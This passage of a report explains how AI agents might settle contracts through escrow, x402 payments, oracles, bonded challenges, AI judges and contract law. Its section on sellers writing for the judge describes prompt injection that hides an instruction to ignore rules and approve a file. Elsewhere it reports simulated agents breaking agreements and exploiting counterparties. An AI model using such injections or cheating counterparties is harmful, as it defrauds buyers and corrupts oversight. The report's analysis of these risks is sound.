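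The buyer can't withdraw the money on its own before the deadline, which gives the seller some protection while it works. The draft also requires the buyer to state the price it expects when it locks up the money, so that the seller can't raise the price at the last moment. However, the sample code published with the draft leaves out this check.

Suppose the seller delivers at 17:50 on Friday and the evaluator hasn't answered by 18:00. The evaluator can still approve the work until somebody asks for the refund. If the approval and the refund request arrive at about the same time, whichever the network processes first decides the outcome, and the draft provides no appeal. If the refund comes first and the buyer already has the file, the buyer gains $150 and the seller loses $60.

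This is especially risky for the seller when the buyer is also the evaluator, which the draft allows for jobs without a third party. As in the translation example, the buyer can then keep the work and get a refund by staying silent, so the seller must again deliver first and trust the buyer to pay. The buyer is at risk if the seller controls the evaluator. In the developer forum thread on the draft, *ERC-8183*, one participant passed on a warning that a seller could do this secretly, by controlling the evaluator's address as well as its own. The seller could then approve an empty delivery and collect the $100, and the public record would look normal.

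One remedy is to give the evaluator extra time. Unibase's *ERC-8183 Settlement*, a version of the program, blocks refunds for submitted work until a grace period has passed. But the seller still loses the payment if the evaluator stays silent throughout. A program could instead pay the seller when the evaluator says nothing. This protects the seller from a silent buyer, but a buyer whose agent is offline might then pay for an empty file.

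Mohammadkhani and colleagues deal with another timing problem, in which the seller delivers on time but the request for payment reaches the blockchain too late. They set an earlier deadline for delivery:

latest delivery time + safety margin < time at which the buyer can take the money back

The margin covers the time needed to send the request, get it onto the blockchain and make it final, plus any difference between clocks. It allows 60 seconds for sending, 120 seconds for inclusion and 30 seconds for clock differences, and the total is expected to stay under five minutes. With a five-minute margin and a refund time of 18:00, the dataset seller would have to deliver before 17:55. The program does not pay if the recorded delivery time is later. For a booking such as a hotel room, the refund time must also come before the hotel's own reservation runs out, so that the buyer's money isn't stuck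 after the hotel has given the room away.

Congestion can still delay the payment request past 18:00. The buyer can then take the money back even though the seller has delivered, so Mohammadkhani and colleagues require the operator, the company that runs the escrow service, to compensate the seller. The seller has to trust that the operator has enough money. All three authors work at XDC AI, which would be the operator in their planned deployment. They haven't yet published measurements from a working system.

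### What code can settle without a judge

Perfect checking is realistic only for some goods. It's easiest when both sides are trading assets recorded on the same blockchain. Suppose the wholesaler's agent wants to exchange dollar stablecoins for euro stablecoins. A program can make both transfers in one transaction, and if either fails, the network cancels the other, so neither side can take the other's tokens and keep its own. The trade needs no evaluator or refund deadline. But assets on different blockchains can't share a transaction, so traders need linked escrows, which require deadlines.

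Some token exchanges, however, are not all-or-nothing. Crapis and colleagues describe a buyer who hires an agent to convert one stablecoin into another. Suppose the buyer wants to convert $1,000 and locks up a $5 fee. An add-on to the escrow program forwards the $1,000 to the agent, which is supposed to deposit the other stablecoin when it submits its work. If the agent keeps the $1,000 and submits nothing, the program refunds only the $5. This design lets an agent without money of its own do the job, but the buyer has to trust it with the $1,000.

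A digital file takes more work, because the program has to connect payment to something that isn't a token. This is possible if the seller can prove that the file is correct without first giving it away. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The dataset sale could then work like this:

1. The seller encrypts the dataset and sends it to the buyer's agent with a cryptographic fingerprint of the key that opens it. The seller also sends a proof that the encrypted file passes the agreed tests and that this key opens it.
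2. The buyer's agent checks the proof and locks $100 in a program. The program will pay the seller if it reveals a key with the right fingerprint before the deadline.
3. The seller sends the key to the program, which checks the fingerprint and pays the $100.
4. The buyer's agent reads the key from the public ledger and opens the file.

If the seller never reveals the key, the buyer gets the money back and has a file it can't read. The seller has to reveal the key well before the deadline. Otherwise, the deadline may pass while the seller's payment request is still waiting, and the buyer's agent could read the key from the request and then collect a refund. This method suits a dataset that the seller already has. A seller that cleans the data to order spends $60 before the buyer has committed anything, so it might want a deposit.

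The proof covers only the tests the two sides agreed on. These tests might require 4,000 rows, no duplicates and only postcodes from an official list. A file could pass all three and still contain garden centres that closed years ago. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar difficulty with proving that an agent's code is trustworthy. They say that properties such as the absence of known vulnerabilities are too open-ended to turn easily into a proof.

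*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes a smart contract as serving "simultaneously as the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system". Its example is an agent that does a computation and submits cryptographic proof that it finished. The claim is reasonable here, since the contract can check everything the buyer paid for. But the 500 translated product descriptions still need an outside judge, because no proof of this kind can show that the Portuguese reads naturally.

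Mohammadkhani and colleagues therefore match the payment condition to the goods. For assets on a blockchain, the program can verify delivery itself. For freelance work whose quality matters, it waits for the buyer to accept the work or for an arbiter to rule on it. For shipped orders, it pays on a signed record from the software that connects the program to the seller's order system, and allows a period for challenges, for example 24 hours. The record shows what the software reported, but it doesn't prove that the carrier collected the parcel.

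### Paying for a response with x402

Agents often pay in a simpler way, without escrow. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 as a protocol for paying a web server as part of the request for a page, file or other resource. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside for browsers that would pay for content as they went. Allen and colleagues say that such small payments never caught on because people found it tiring to decide whether each item was worth a few cents. An agent can make these decisions by following a spending policy.

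If the dataset seller used x402 for a fixed-price download, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The buyer's agent asks the seller's server for the dataset.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its payment terms, including the price of $100, the token it accepts, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that payment and sends the request again with the signature attached.
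4. The server checks the signature and the buyer's balance. It usually leaves this to a payment service called a facilitator.
5. The facilitator sends the transfer to the blockchain, and the $100 goes to the seller. As Xiong and colleagues note, the token is in practice USDC, a dollar stablecoin.
6. The server returns the dataset with a receipt for the payment.

The server may prepare the file before or during the fifth step. The buyer doesn't need an account with the seller. Coinbase says its own facilitator settles payments in about a second.

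The signature fixes the amount, the recipient, the blockchain and the expiry time, so nobody can turn a $100 payment into a $1,000 one. But it doesn't make the payment depend on what is in the file. Some server software skips the transfer when the server reports an error, but a server that sends 4,000 rows of nonsense reports a success. The buyer then loses $100, just as if it had paid first in the original example. This may not matter much for a one-cent database query, since the buyer can stop using a bad seller after the first query, but it matters more for a $100 dataset.

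x402 has several payment schemes. The one in the example is called "exact". With "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, so the buyer has to trust the seller to measure it honestly. Another scheme, for large numbers of small payments, collects many authorisations and settles them together. x402's documentation also lists "auth-capture", in which an escrow holds the money and later pays the seller or returns it to the buyer. Adoption of this last scheme is uneven. Coinbase includes it in its software for buyers, but tells sellers to keep authorisation holds in their own billing systems.

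Even auth-capture doesn't necessarily hold the money until the response is known to be good. In the version that Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe, the operator can "capture" the money, which pays the seller, or "void" the hold, which returns it to the buyer. The buyer can reclaim the money only after the hold expires. If the operator captures it before the seller delivers, the escrow no longer protects the buyer, who has to challenge the payment or ask for a refund. An agent that sees "escrow" in a payment option still needs to find out who can release the money and what evidence they need.

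### Payments that nobody can reverse

Card payments protect buyers in another way. If goods don't arrive, a cardholder can complain to the bank that issued the card, and the bank can take the money back from the seller, which is called a chargeback. Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks*, a page from a payments company, puts the time limit for card disputes at 120 to 540 days. No bank or network operator can reverse an ordinary blockchain transfer.

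Coinbase accordingly tells users that exact and upto payments are irreversible once they settle, and that buyers have to choose carefully whom they pay. To give a refund, the seller has to send the money back in a new transfer. MPP is another protocol for payments by software, and its *Refunds* describes the same arrangement for immediate charges. In both cases, a buyer who has paid a dishonest seller depends on that seller to return the money.

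Chargebacks can be unfair to sellers, however. A buyer could receive a good dataset, tell the bank that it never arrived and, if the bank believed this, get the $100 back. The buyer would then gain $150 and the seller would lose $60, as if the seller had delivered without payment. Final payment protects an honest seller from this, but it doesn't protect an honest buyer from a dishonest seller. Escrow can protect both if the evaluator is reliable.

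Some mistakes by agents are also expensive when payments are final. If a transfer reaches the network but is slow to confirm, an agent might assume it failed and sign a second payment, which Coinbase warns can charge the buyer twice. x402 can block a repeat of the same signed payment, but not a second payment with a new signature. The agent should check the status of the first transfer before trying again.

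Longer holds leave more time to discover mistakes before the seller is paid. In one of its payment services, Coinbase gives the buyer one day to authorise a payment and the seller's side seven days to capture the money, and allows 30 days for refunds. Until capture, the money is still there to return to the buyer, whereas a refund after capture requires someone to provide the money.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues would take refunds first from the seller's account, then from money held back from the seller's earlier sales, and finally from the operator's own funds. They also limit how much each seller can owe in possible refunds, and count quotes toward that limit before buyers accept them. Otherwise, a seller with $90,000 of possible refunds and a limit of $100,000 could issue a hundred $1,000 quotes at once and, if buyers accepted them all, have $190,000 of possible refunds.

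Once the refund period ends, the escrow program won't return any more money. The seller may still owe a refund under consumer law or a warranty, but the seller has to pay it outside the program, and the buyer has to know which person or company to ask.

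## How a contract learns whether the work was done

The escrow in the dataset sale worked because the program could always distinguish a good file from a bad one. Few real programs can do this, and sellers do cheat. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that AI agents in simulated deals broke agreements and exploited cooperative counterparties in 16 to 90% of episodes, often to their own benefit.

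### Why a blockchain can't look things up

Smart contracts can't query outside sources directly because the answers would differ from one moment to the next and the network's computers could not verify one another's results, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Suppose the escrow program could check the seller's download page for the dataset at the deadline. One computer might load the page at 17:59 and find nothing, while another loads it at 18:01 and finds the file. The first would refund the buyer, the second would pay the seller, and the computers would no longer agree on who owns the $100.

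Someone outside the network therefore has to look up the answer and put it on the ledger in a signed transaction, so that every computer reads the same thing. The oracle problem is that the network guarantees that all the copies match, but not that the answer is correct.

A company that runs a contract's only oracle can lie. A common remedy is a committee whose members fetch the data separately and combine their answers. According to Allen and colleagues, the data then stays authentic as long as only a limited share of the members, such as less than a third, are malicious. Authentic data comes from the named source, but it can still be wrong. An oracle can prove that a website reported rain in New York, but not that it rained. Allen and colleagues add that a trustworthy source is often a strong sign of trustworthy data, so the choice of source matters.

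Even proving where data came from takes some work. Suppose the wholesaler's agent complains that 600 of the garden centres in the dataset have closed, and cites an official company register. A screenshot of the register proves little because anyone can forge one. The encrypted connection to the register's website doesn't help either, because the website and the visitor share the key that protects the page, and the visitor could use it to encrypt a made-up page. Oracle designers get around this by keeping the full key from the visitor, for instance by opening the connection inside a protected part of a processor or by splitting the key between the visitor and the oracle. The agent can then prove that the register listed the 600 shops as closed, but not that they are still closed.

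### Tests and signed statements

A contract can decide in four main ways whether the seller has performed.

| How the contract decides | What this could settle in the dataset sale | What the two sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanical test | The file has 4,000 rows, no duplicates and valid postcodes | That the test covers what the buyer cares about |
| A signed statement from a named source | The file arrived at 17:50 | The source, and the secrecy of its key |
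| An AI judge | The corrected addresses look right | The model's judgement, and its resistance to manipulation |
| A claim that stands unless someone challenges it | Anything a challenger can check in time | That somebody is watching, and that whoever rules on a challenge is fair |

Mechanical tests suit Xu's picture of a contract that acts as its own court. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to agents that one party hires from another. The two sides sign a contract that includes a goal and is written in a language precise enough for a machine to check. When the hired agent supplies a valid proof that it has reached the goal, the system releases the escrow. But the design also allows clauses that no formula can judge, such as a requirement that a hotel suit a family.

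Signed statements can cover more facts, but they vary in quality. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a scheme to compensate people for damage that agents cause, and it grades evidence by who can vouch for it. The best evidence is a record that anyone can recompute from public data. Next comes a statement signed by the company that provides the infrastructure, then one signed by software that the agent's operator controls, and last the claimant's own account. Only the top two grades can lead to automatic payment, and weaker evidence goes to an arbitrator. By this standard, a storage company's signed record that the dataset arrived at 17:50 is stronger evidence than a log from the seller's software.

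Good evidence is also harder to get. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their software on a database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service, all running on machines they controlled, so none of the records reached the top two grades. To reach those grades, they would need real providers willing to sign the records and software that can accept them.

### Claims that stand unless someone objects

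Nobody publishes signed statements about whether a particular dataset is good, so a contract can instead let the seller claim that it is, and pay the seller unless someone objects. The seller backs the claim with a bond, which is money it loses if the claim is found to be false. Anyone who disagrees can post their own bond within a set period. A vote or an arbitrator then decides, and the winner takes the loser's bond. People call this optimistic settlement because the contract treats the claim as true until someone challenges it.

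The best-known example is UMA, a protocol that settles bets on Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Kota says UMA's challenge period lasts between two hours and two days. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 159,447 proposed answers in Polymarket's records and only 1,604 disputes, about 1%.

The small number of disputes could mean that nearly all the answers were right or that hardly anyone checked them. Allen and colleagues report that human proposers to UMA are right 98.2% of the time, which favours the first explanation. But traders with money on the outcome have a good reason to check the answers, and there is no such group for a $100 dataset.

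Bindschaedler and colleagues work out how confident a challenger needs to be. Let *b* be the claimant's bond, *g* the ratio of the challenger's bond to it, *c* the cost of inspecting the claim, and *p* the probability that the challenge succeeds. The challenger gains *b* if it wins, loses *gb* if it doesn't, and pays *c* either way:

expected gain = *pb* − (1 − *p*)*gb* − *c*

This is zero when *p*(*b* + *gb*) = *gb* + *c*. Dividing both sides by *b*(1 + *g*) gives the threshold:

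*p\** = (*g* + *c*/*b*)/(1 + *g*)

If the claimant's bond is $100, the challenger has to match it (*g* = 1) and inspection costs $10, then *p\** = (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. The challenger needs to be at least 55% sure of winning.

Inspection doesn't necessarily cost less for a smaller job. If the bond is $20 and inspection still costs $10, the threshold rises to 0.75. With a $10 bond it is 1, so only a challenger who is certain to win would break even. With a bond below $10, a challenge loses money even if the claim is obviously false. A contract could require a smaller bond from challengers, which lowers the threshold but also makes it cheaper to harass honest sellers with groundless disputes.

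A buyer has more reason to object than a stranger because it also gets its money back if the objection succeeds. With a $100 refund at stake, the buyer in the first example breaks even at about 37%. But for a $5 job with a $5 bond, a buyer that must spend $10 on inspection would still need to be certain just to break even.

A watcher that can check whether a claim is true before posting a bond will challenge only false claims. In the $100 example, it pays $10 per inspection and wins $100 for each false claim it finds, so inspecting is worthwhile if at least one claim in ten is false. Once watchers have deterred most cheating, they earn too little to keep inspecting, and cheating becomes safer again.

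Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated dishonest claimants inflating their losses with nobody challenging them. Losses came to about five times those in the run without an adversary. They used synthetic data, so the multiple is weak evidence about real markets, but they acknowledge that small or unusual claims will stay exposed until someone pays watchers to check them. Cheap AI checks might help. Kota reports that UMA's answering bot costs about half a cent per question, and at that price even a $5 claim is worth inspecting if the bot is right often enough.

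### When a challenge goes to a vote

On UMA, people who have locked up its tokens vote on disputed answers, usually within four days. Polymarket users traded about $7 million in a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Somebody proposed "Yes" too early and somebody else challenged it. The challenge worked as intended, but the vote still settled the market as "Yes". *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was wrong, because publicly available evidence showed there was no qualifying agreement.

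They trace the problem to the finality of the vote. The system treats whatever the majority chooses as correct, and nothing independent can show that it was wrong. Once the real outcome is clear, an attacker can buy the losing contracts for almost nothing, swing the vote and collect the full payout. *SoK* (2025), a review of decentralised prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that thirteen controlled over 65%, enough to pass a decision. Voters also have an incentive to vote as they expect the majority to, whatever the evidence.

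To deter corrupt votes, UMA relies partly on the damage they would do to the value of the voters' own tokens. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what an attacker can win in a particular market and doesn't compensate the traders who were cheated. The review adds that a falling token price makes the next attack cheaper.

Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but require voters to lock up at least as much as an attacker could gain. A second, more trusted body could review a suspicious result and confiscate the stakes of those who voted for a wrong answer. Voters would also receive a payment large enough to cover the work of checking. In simulations on past Polymarket and UMA data, this payment was at most about $120 for 99% of the markets that the system accepted, or about $20 if checking was cheap. That is little for a market worth millions, but $120 is more than the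 price of the dataset. The design still depends on the second body being honest.

Disputes can also go to a decentralised jury. Kleros, the main example, selects jurors according to how many tokens they have locked up. Bindschaedler and colleagues send it the claims that signed records can't settle. As they describe its rules, which they say they haven't verified, the party that requests arbitration pays the fee, and the winner recovers its costs from the loser's deposit. Their public test used a stand-in because Kleros doesn't operate on that test network, so their work provides no evidence of how well jurors would judge a dataset. Network fees for a disputed claim came to $185 at the Ethereum prices they assumed, before any payment to jurors, but the same steps would cost about 7 cents at the prices they measured on the test network.

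*SoK* recommends secret ballots, so that voters can't follow the majority. It also recommends starting with small panels and using larger, more expensive ones on appeal. An attacker then has to capture a bigger group each time the other side appeals, while most cases remain cheap.

No voting system can fix a badly framed question, however. More than $200 million was traded on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He then appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, but the voters said "No", which infuriated many traders. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship in which the program could accept only one winner, but the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. Market creators try to clear up doubts by issuing official clarifications. Nechepurenko counted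 1,549 of these, most of which came after the program had requested an answer but before anyone had proposed one.

### How many mistakes a judge can make

Every judge makes some mistakes, and the dataset sale can survive a few. The calculation below is this report's own. Suppose the judge rejects good work with probability *r* and accepts worthless work with probability *f*. The seller cares only about money, a worthless file costs nothing to make, and the seller loses its bond if the judge rejects the file. Its expected profits are:

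- **Honest work:** (1 − *r*) × price − *r* × bond − cost
- **Worthless file:** *f* × price − (1 − *f*) × bond

Subtracting the second from the first shows that honest work pays at least as well if:

(1 − *r* − *f*) × (price + bond) ≥ cost

Honest work must also be profitable at all, or an honest seller will stay away:

(1 − *r*) × price − *r* × bond ≥ cost

As before, the price is $100 and cleaning the data costs $60.

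| Good work rejected (*r*) | Worthless work accepted (*f*) | Bond | Profit from honest work | Profit from a worthless file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | $0 | $30 | $20 |
| 10% | 40% | $0 | $30 | $40 |
| 10% | 40% | $50 | $25 | $10 |
| 30% | 40% | $50 | −$5 | $10 |

In the second row, the judge is so lenient that cheating pays better. A $50 bond corrects this in the third row. But a worthless file still earns $10 on average, so someone who can't clean data at all might submit one anyway. A bond of at least $67 would deter them.

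No bond works with the judge in the fourth row. The bond must be at least $100 to make honest work more profitable than cheating, but an honest seller loses it in three cases out of ten and so can't make a profit if it is more than about $33. If *r* and *f* add up to 1 or more, honest work is no more likely to be approved than a worthless file, so a bond of any size is useless.

The contract also has to limit how many times a seller can submit work. If a judge accepts 5% of worthless files and its mistakes are independent, a seller who submits ten worthless files has about a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted. If the buyer receives the seller's forfeited bond, the buyer gains from every wrongful rejection, so the buyer shouldn't have any influence over the judge.

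### How accurate AI judges are

AI judges are fast and cheap, and several studies have tested them on prediction markets, where the outcome eventually becomes known. Allen and colleagues cite an experiment by Chainlink Labs, part of an oracle company, in which GPT-4o answered 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions correctly. It got 99.7% of the sports questions right. Models do worse when the answer depends on the order of events or takes a lot of work to find.

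Kota investigated whether several models would do better than one. The study used 1,189 questions from markets that closed after May 2025 on Kalshi, a regulated prediction market in the United States. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same set of up to ten web sources. (The OpenAI model is listed as GPT-5 Nano in the study's text but as GPT-4o in its results tables.) In one arrangement, the models answered separately and then voted. In the other, each model also read the others' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

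| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Worst single model | 81.2% |
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Separate answers, majority vote | 82.9% |
| Separate answers, votes weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.1% |

If the models had made independent mistakes, a majority of three would have been right about 91% of the time. But they tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was wrong 77% of the time. Voting doesn't help much when the models share a weakness or receive the same incomplete evidence. On one question about whether the S&P 500 would pass a certain level, the sources contained only old forecasts, and all three models answered that it hadn't. A model judging a contract might likewise rule that a seller hadn't delivered simply because nobody had shown it the delivery record.

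The study's figures don't support Kota's explanation that the result after discussion was poor because confidently wrong models talked others out of correct answers. The models changed only 88 answers after reading one another's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, and a net loss of two can hardly account for a difference of seven percentage points. The gap seems to have existed before the discussion. When all three models agreed beforehand, they were right 80% of the time in this arrangement, compared with 88% in the other. Something else, perhaps the instructions, must have differed, so the experiment doesn't settle whether discussion harms AI judges.

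When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. When they all agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 98% of the time, but this covered only 47% of the questions. Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. Kota set the confidence cut-off and measured accuracy on the same questions, so the cut-off might work less well on new ones.

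These figures come from judging prediction markets, so they give only a sense of scale for judging a dataset. An AI judge that is wrong 17% of the time in both directions would just satisfy the first condition without a bond, since (1 − 0.17 − 0.17) × $100 = $66, which is more than the $60 cost. At 24% in both directions, the result is $52, which is less than the cost, so cheating pays better. All three models were small or old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better, but they would still need the right evidence.

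AI judges might also replace the voters in a dispute. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket markets and only the information available before the vote. The models agreed with UMA's final result in 71 to 90% of cases. Because this measures agreement with the voters rather than accuracy, a model that gave the right answer on a market like the Ukraine mineral deal would have been marked wrong.

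### Sellers who write for the judge

None of the prediction-market studies had a contestant trying to fool the models. In a sale, the judge has to read something written by the seller, who wants a particular verdict. The seller could use prompt injection, for example by hiding a line in the dataset that tells the judge to ignore its instructions and approve the file.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of AI judges and security. One of them, from 2024, describes an attack that makes a judge prefer whichever answer the attacker chooses. The review also describes position bias, in which the order of the candidates affects the verdict even without an attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that injected text can produce favourable verdicts regardless of the content being judged, that defences such as using several judges only partly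 help, and that judges fail systematically on cases unlike those they were tested on. It studies judges that assess the safety of AI systems, but a commercial judge would also see new kinds of work all the time.

Some LLM judges resist attacks better than others. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared attacks and defences across models and instructions, and found that its standard attacks had only limited success against PAI-Judge, a system in real-world use. Buyers and sellers would therefore need test results for the particular judge they plan to use, including results from tests by people trying to deceive it.

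*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI judges for complex tasks in markets where agents trade with one another. The judge would receive the work and the contract's requirements and return a pass or a fail, and the smart contract would then act on that result. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for releasing or refunding an agent's fee.

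Tomašev and colleagues say in a footnote that judges need robust protection against manipulation, must come from independent bodies and must undergo strict performance assessments. Their proposal depends heavily on these conditions. Independence would stop a seller from owning the judge, but Kota's results suggest that judges from separate companies can still make the same mistakes. A performance assessment may also go out of date as soon as sellers find a new way to manipulate the judge.

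Manipulation raises *f*, the chance that worthless work is accepted. If a judge rejects 17% of good datasets and a hidden instruction raises its acceptance of worthless ones to 70%, the bond would have to exceed $360 to make honest work the seller's better choice. But an honest seller would expect to lose money with any bond above about $135. Tomašev and colleagues would stop the payment and call in further oversight when work fails verification. This gives an honest seller a second chance, but it doesn't catch successful manipulation, because the worthless work passes and the contract pays without further review.

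The two firms could instead give the buyer a day to challenge the AI judge's pass before the money moves. As further precautions, Allen and colleagues suggest using AI oracles only where the total payout is small and letting a model decline to answer when it is unsure. For the $100 dataset, a human reviewer might then see only the doubtful cases. For a $5 job, even one review could cost more than the work, so the two sides would have to accept the judge's mistakes.

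## Terms that code cannot state and the part left to courts

Even a perfect judge can only compare the work with the agreed terms, and the terms may not cover what happened. Suppose the translation firm's agent notices that the German text for a hedge trimmer gives the wrong blade length. It could translate the mistake, correct it, or stop and ask, which might delay the whole order. Economists would call this contract incomplete, because it fixes the price, the languages and the deadline but has no term for errors in the originals, which neither agent thought about.

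### Why parties leave gaps

Parties often have good reasons for leaving gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects explanations from economists and legal scholars. The parties may fail to foresee a circumstance, or decide that a clause about it would cost more than it is worth. They may leave out a term, such as a promise to "try hard", because no court could verify it at a reasonable cost. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide when more information is available. A party may also stay silent to protect a secret. If the translation firm knows that its software handles technical vocabulary badly, asking for a clause about it would reveal the weakness.

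AI agents change some of these costs. A clause is worth writing if it costs less to write than the loss it is expected to prevent. If errors in the originals cause trouble in one order out of 1,000, and the trouble costs $180, the clause is worth 18 cents per order. A lawyer would charge more than that for a minute of work, but a language model may be able to draft the clause for less. Agents may therefore write longer contracts than people do, but they still can't write complete ones, because just twenty yes-or-no circumstances can combine in more than a million ways. Cheaper drafting also doesn't make it easier to verify whether a text reads naturally.

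### How outside rules complete a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use this research to explain a problem in AI design. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. They can't write one that covers every case, for much the same reasons that parties can't write complete contracts.
2. Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and shared norms supply implied terms. People also expect to pay for breaking those terms, through damages, lost business or guilt.
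3. A system that pursues only its stated reward has no access to these implied terms.
4. Developers will therefore have to build systems that can predict what a community would condemn and treat it as a cost.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who earns a fixed sum for every box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot that learned the job in an empty room, and gets a reward only for moving boxes, will ignore the vase and may knock it over. A general rule against breaking things wouldn't solve this, because if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want developers to build systems that can work out which norms apply, rather than build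 in a fixed list.

The third step fits the systems of 2018 better than today's language models. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text about accidents, apologies and lawsuits, and will probably advise the worker to walk around the vase. But the fourth step requires the system both to read norms and to act as if it would be penalized for breaking them. It may not do the second, much as the simulated agents broke their agreements.

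A difficulty would remain even if agents understood and respected the norms. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, human parties expect a neutral process to fill the gaps and can reason about its likely result. Two language models might each give a sensible answer about the hedge trimmer and still disagree, especially if one is instructed to protect the seller. Agents that interpret terms better should have fewer disputes, but someone still needs the authority to settle those that remain.

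### Five cases that an escrow program gets wrong

The escrow program holding the $180 can't read norms. It responds only to the buyer's signed approval, the deadline and a refund request. Contract law has long-standing doctrines for cases where following the agreed words would be unfair or pointless.

| | What happens | What the program does | What a court might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The seller's agent misplaces a decimal point and quotes $1.80. | It holds and pays $1.80. | Set the contract aside, if the buyer knew that the price was a slip |
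| Fraud | The seller wins the order with a sample stolen from a competitor, and the buyer approves poor work. | It pays $180. | Let the buyer cancel the contract and recover the money |
| Impossibility | The file service named in the contract closes on Thursday, so the seller can't deliver as agreed. | It refunds the buyer, even if the seller has finished the work. | End both sides' duties and, in some countries, award the seller something for its costs |
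| Illegality | The descriptions advertise a weedkiller that is illegal in Portugal. | It pays on approval. | Refuse to enforce the contract |
| Agreed change | The two firms move the deadline to Monday. | It refunds the buyer on Saturday if the buyer asks. | Hold the buyer to the new deadline |

The last case is the easiest to fix in code, since the program can include a function that changes the deadline when both parties sign. This doesn't help with mistake or fraud, because the party that gains from the error has no reason to sign. In the other two cases, somebody has to judge whether delivery was really impossible or the purpose really illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) reports that existing English principles of frustration, the legal term for impossible performance, should be sufficient for smart contracts. The practical difficulty is stopping the program. *Smart legal contracts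 under English law*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, recommends a "kill switch", with ordinary dispute resolution to decide whether anyone may use it. If there is no switch, a court can still order whoever received the money to pay it back, provided that the court can find them and they are solvent.

### Contracts that no person has read

A court has to accept that a contract exists before it can fill the gaps in it. The translation firm might argue that the two agents never made a contract, because no person at either company read their messages.

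The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute for US states, already addressed this argument. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted it. Massachusetts's version of the relevant part, the General Court's *Section 14*, provides that the parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The same section leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. It would therefore defeat the translation firm's argument, but it would not settle the question about the hedge trimmer.

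The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), is broader and expressly includes systems that can produce different outputs from the same input, as language models often do. It bars courts from rejecting a contract merely because its terms are in computer code or depend on a data source that keeps changing, such as an oracle's price feed. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

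An optional article prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If this article applied to the agent that spent $4,800 on a web address, the purchase would still stand, because the honest seller had no way of knowing that the wholesaler didn't expect it. The buyer probably couldn't rely on the $1.80 quote, because any buyer of translations should realise that nobody means to charge a third of a cent per text.

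The model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Its optional article applies only if the state enacts that article too and the parties haven't agreed otherwise. UNCITRAL adopted the text in July 2024, and on 4 December the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on it, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), without a vote. More than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024), but that figure doesn't cover the new model law.

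The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in November 2021 that smart legal contracts need no new statute. It defines these as binding contracts in which a program defines or performs some of the obligations. The program may only carry out terms written in prose, or it may contain some or all of the terms itself. Contracts written only in code cause the most trouble, because it can be unclear whether the parties have agreed to anything and what the code means (University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2021). But the law firm Slaughter and May expects few of these.

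The commission would interpret such code by asking what it means to a "reasonable coder", according to Legal Futures, a legal news site. Suppose the prose gives the translation firm until the end of Friday, but the program allows refunds from the first minute of Friday. A competent coder would know exactly what the program does, but the court would still have to decide whether the program or the prose sets the deadline. The commission therefore advises parties to agree on the role of the code at the outset, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The commission also wants further work on which country's courts and law should govern these contracts, a question that arises whenever two agents' principals are in different countries.

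### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

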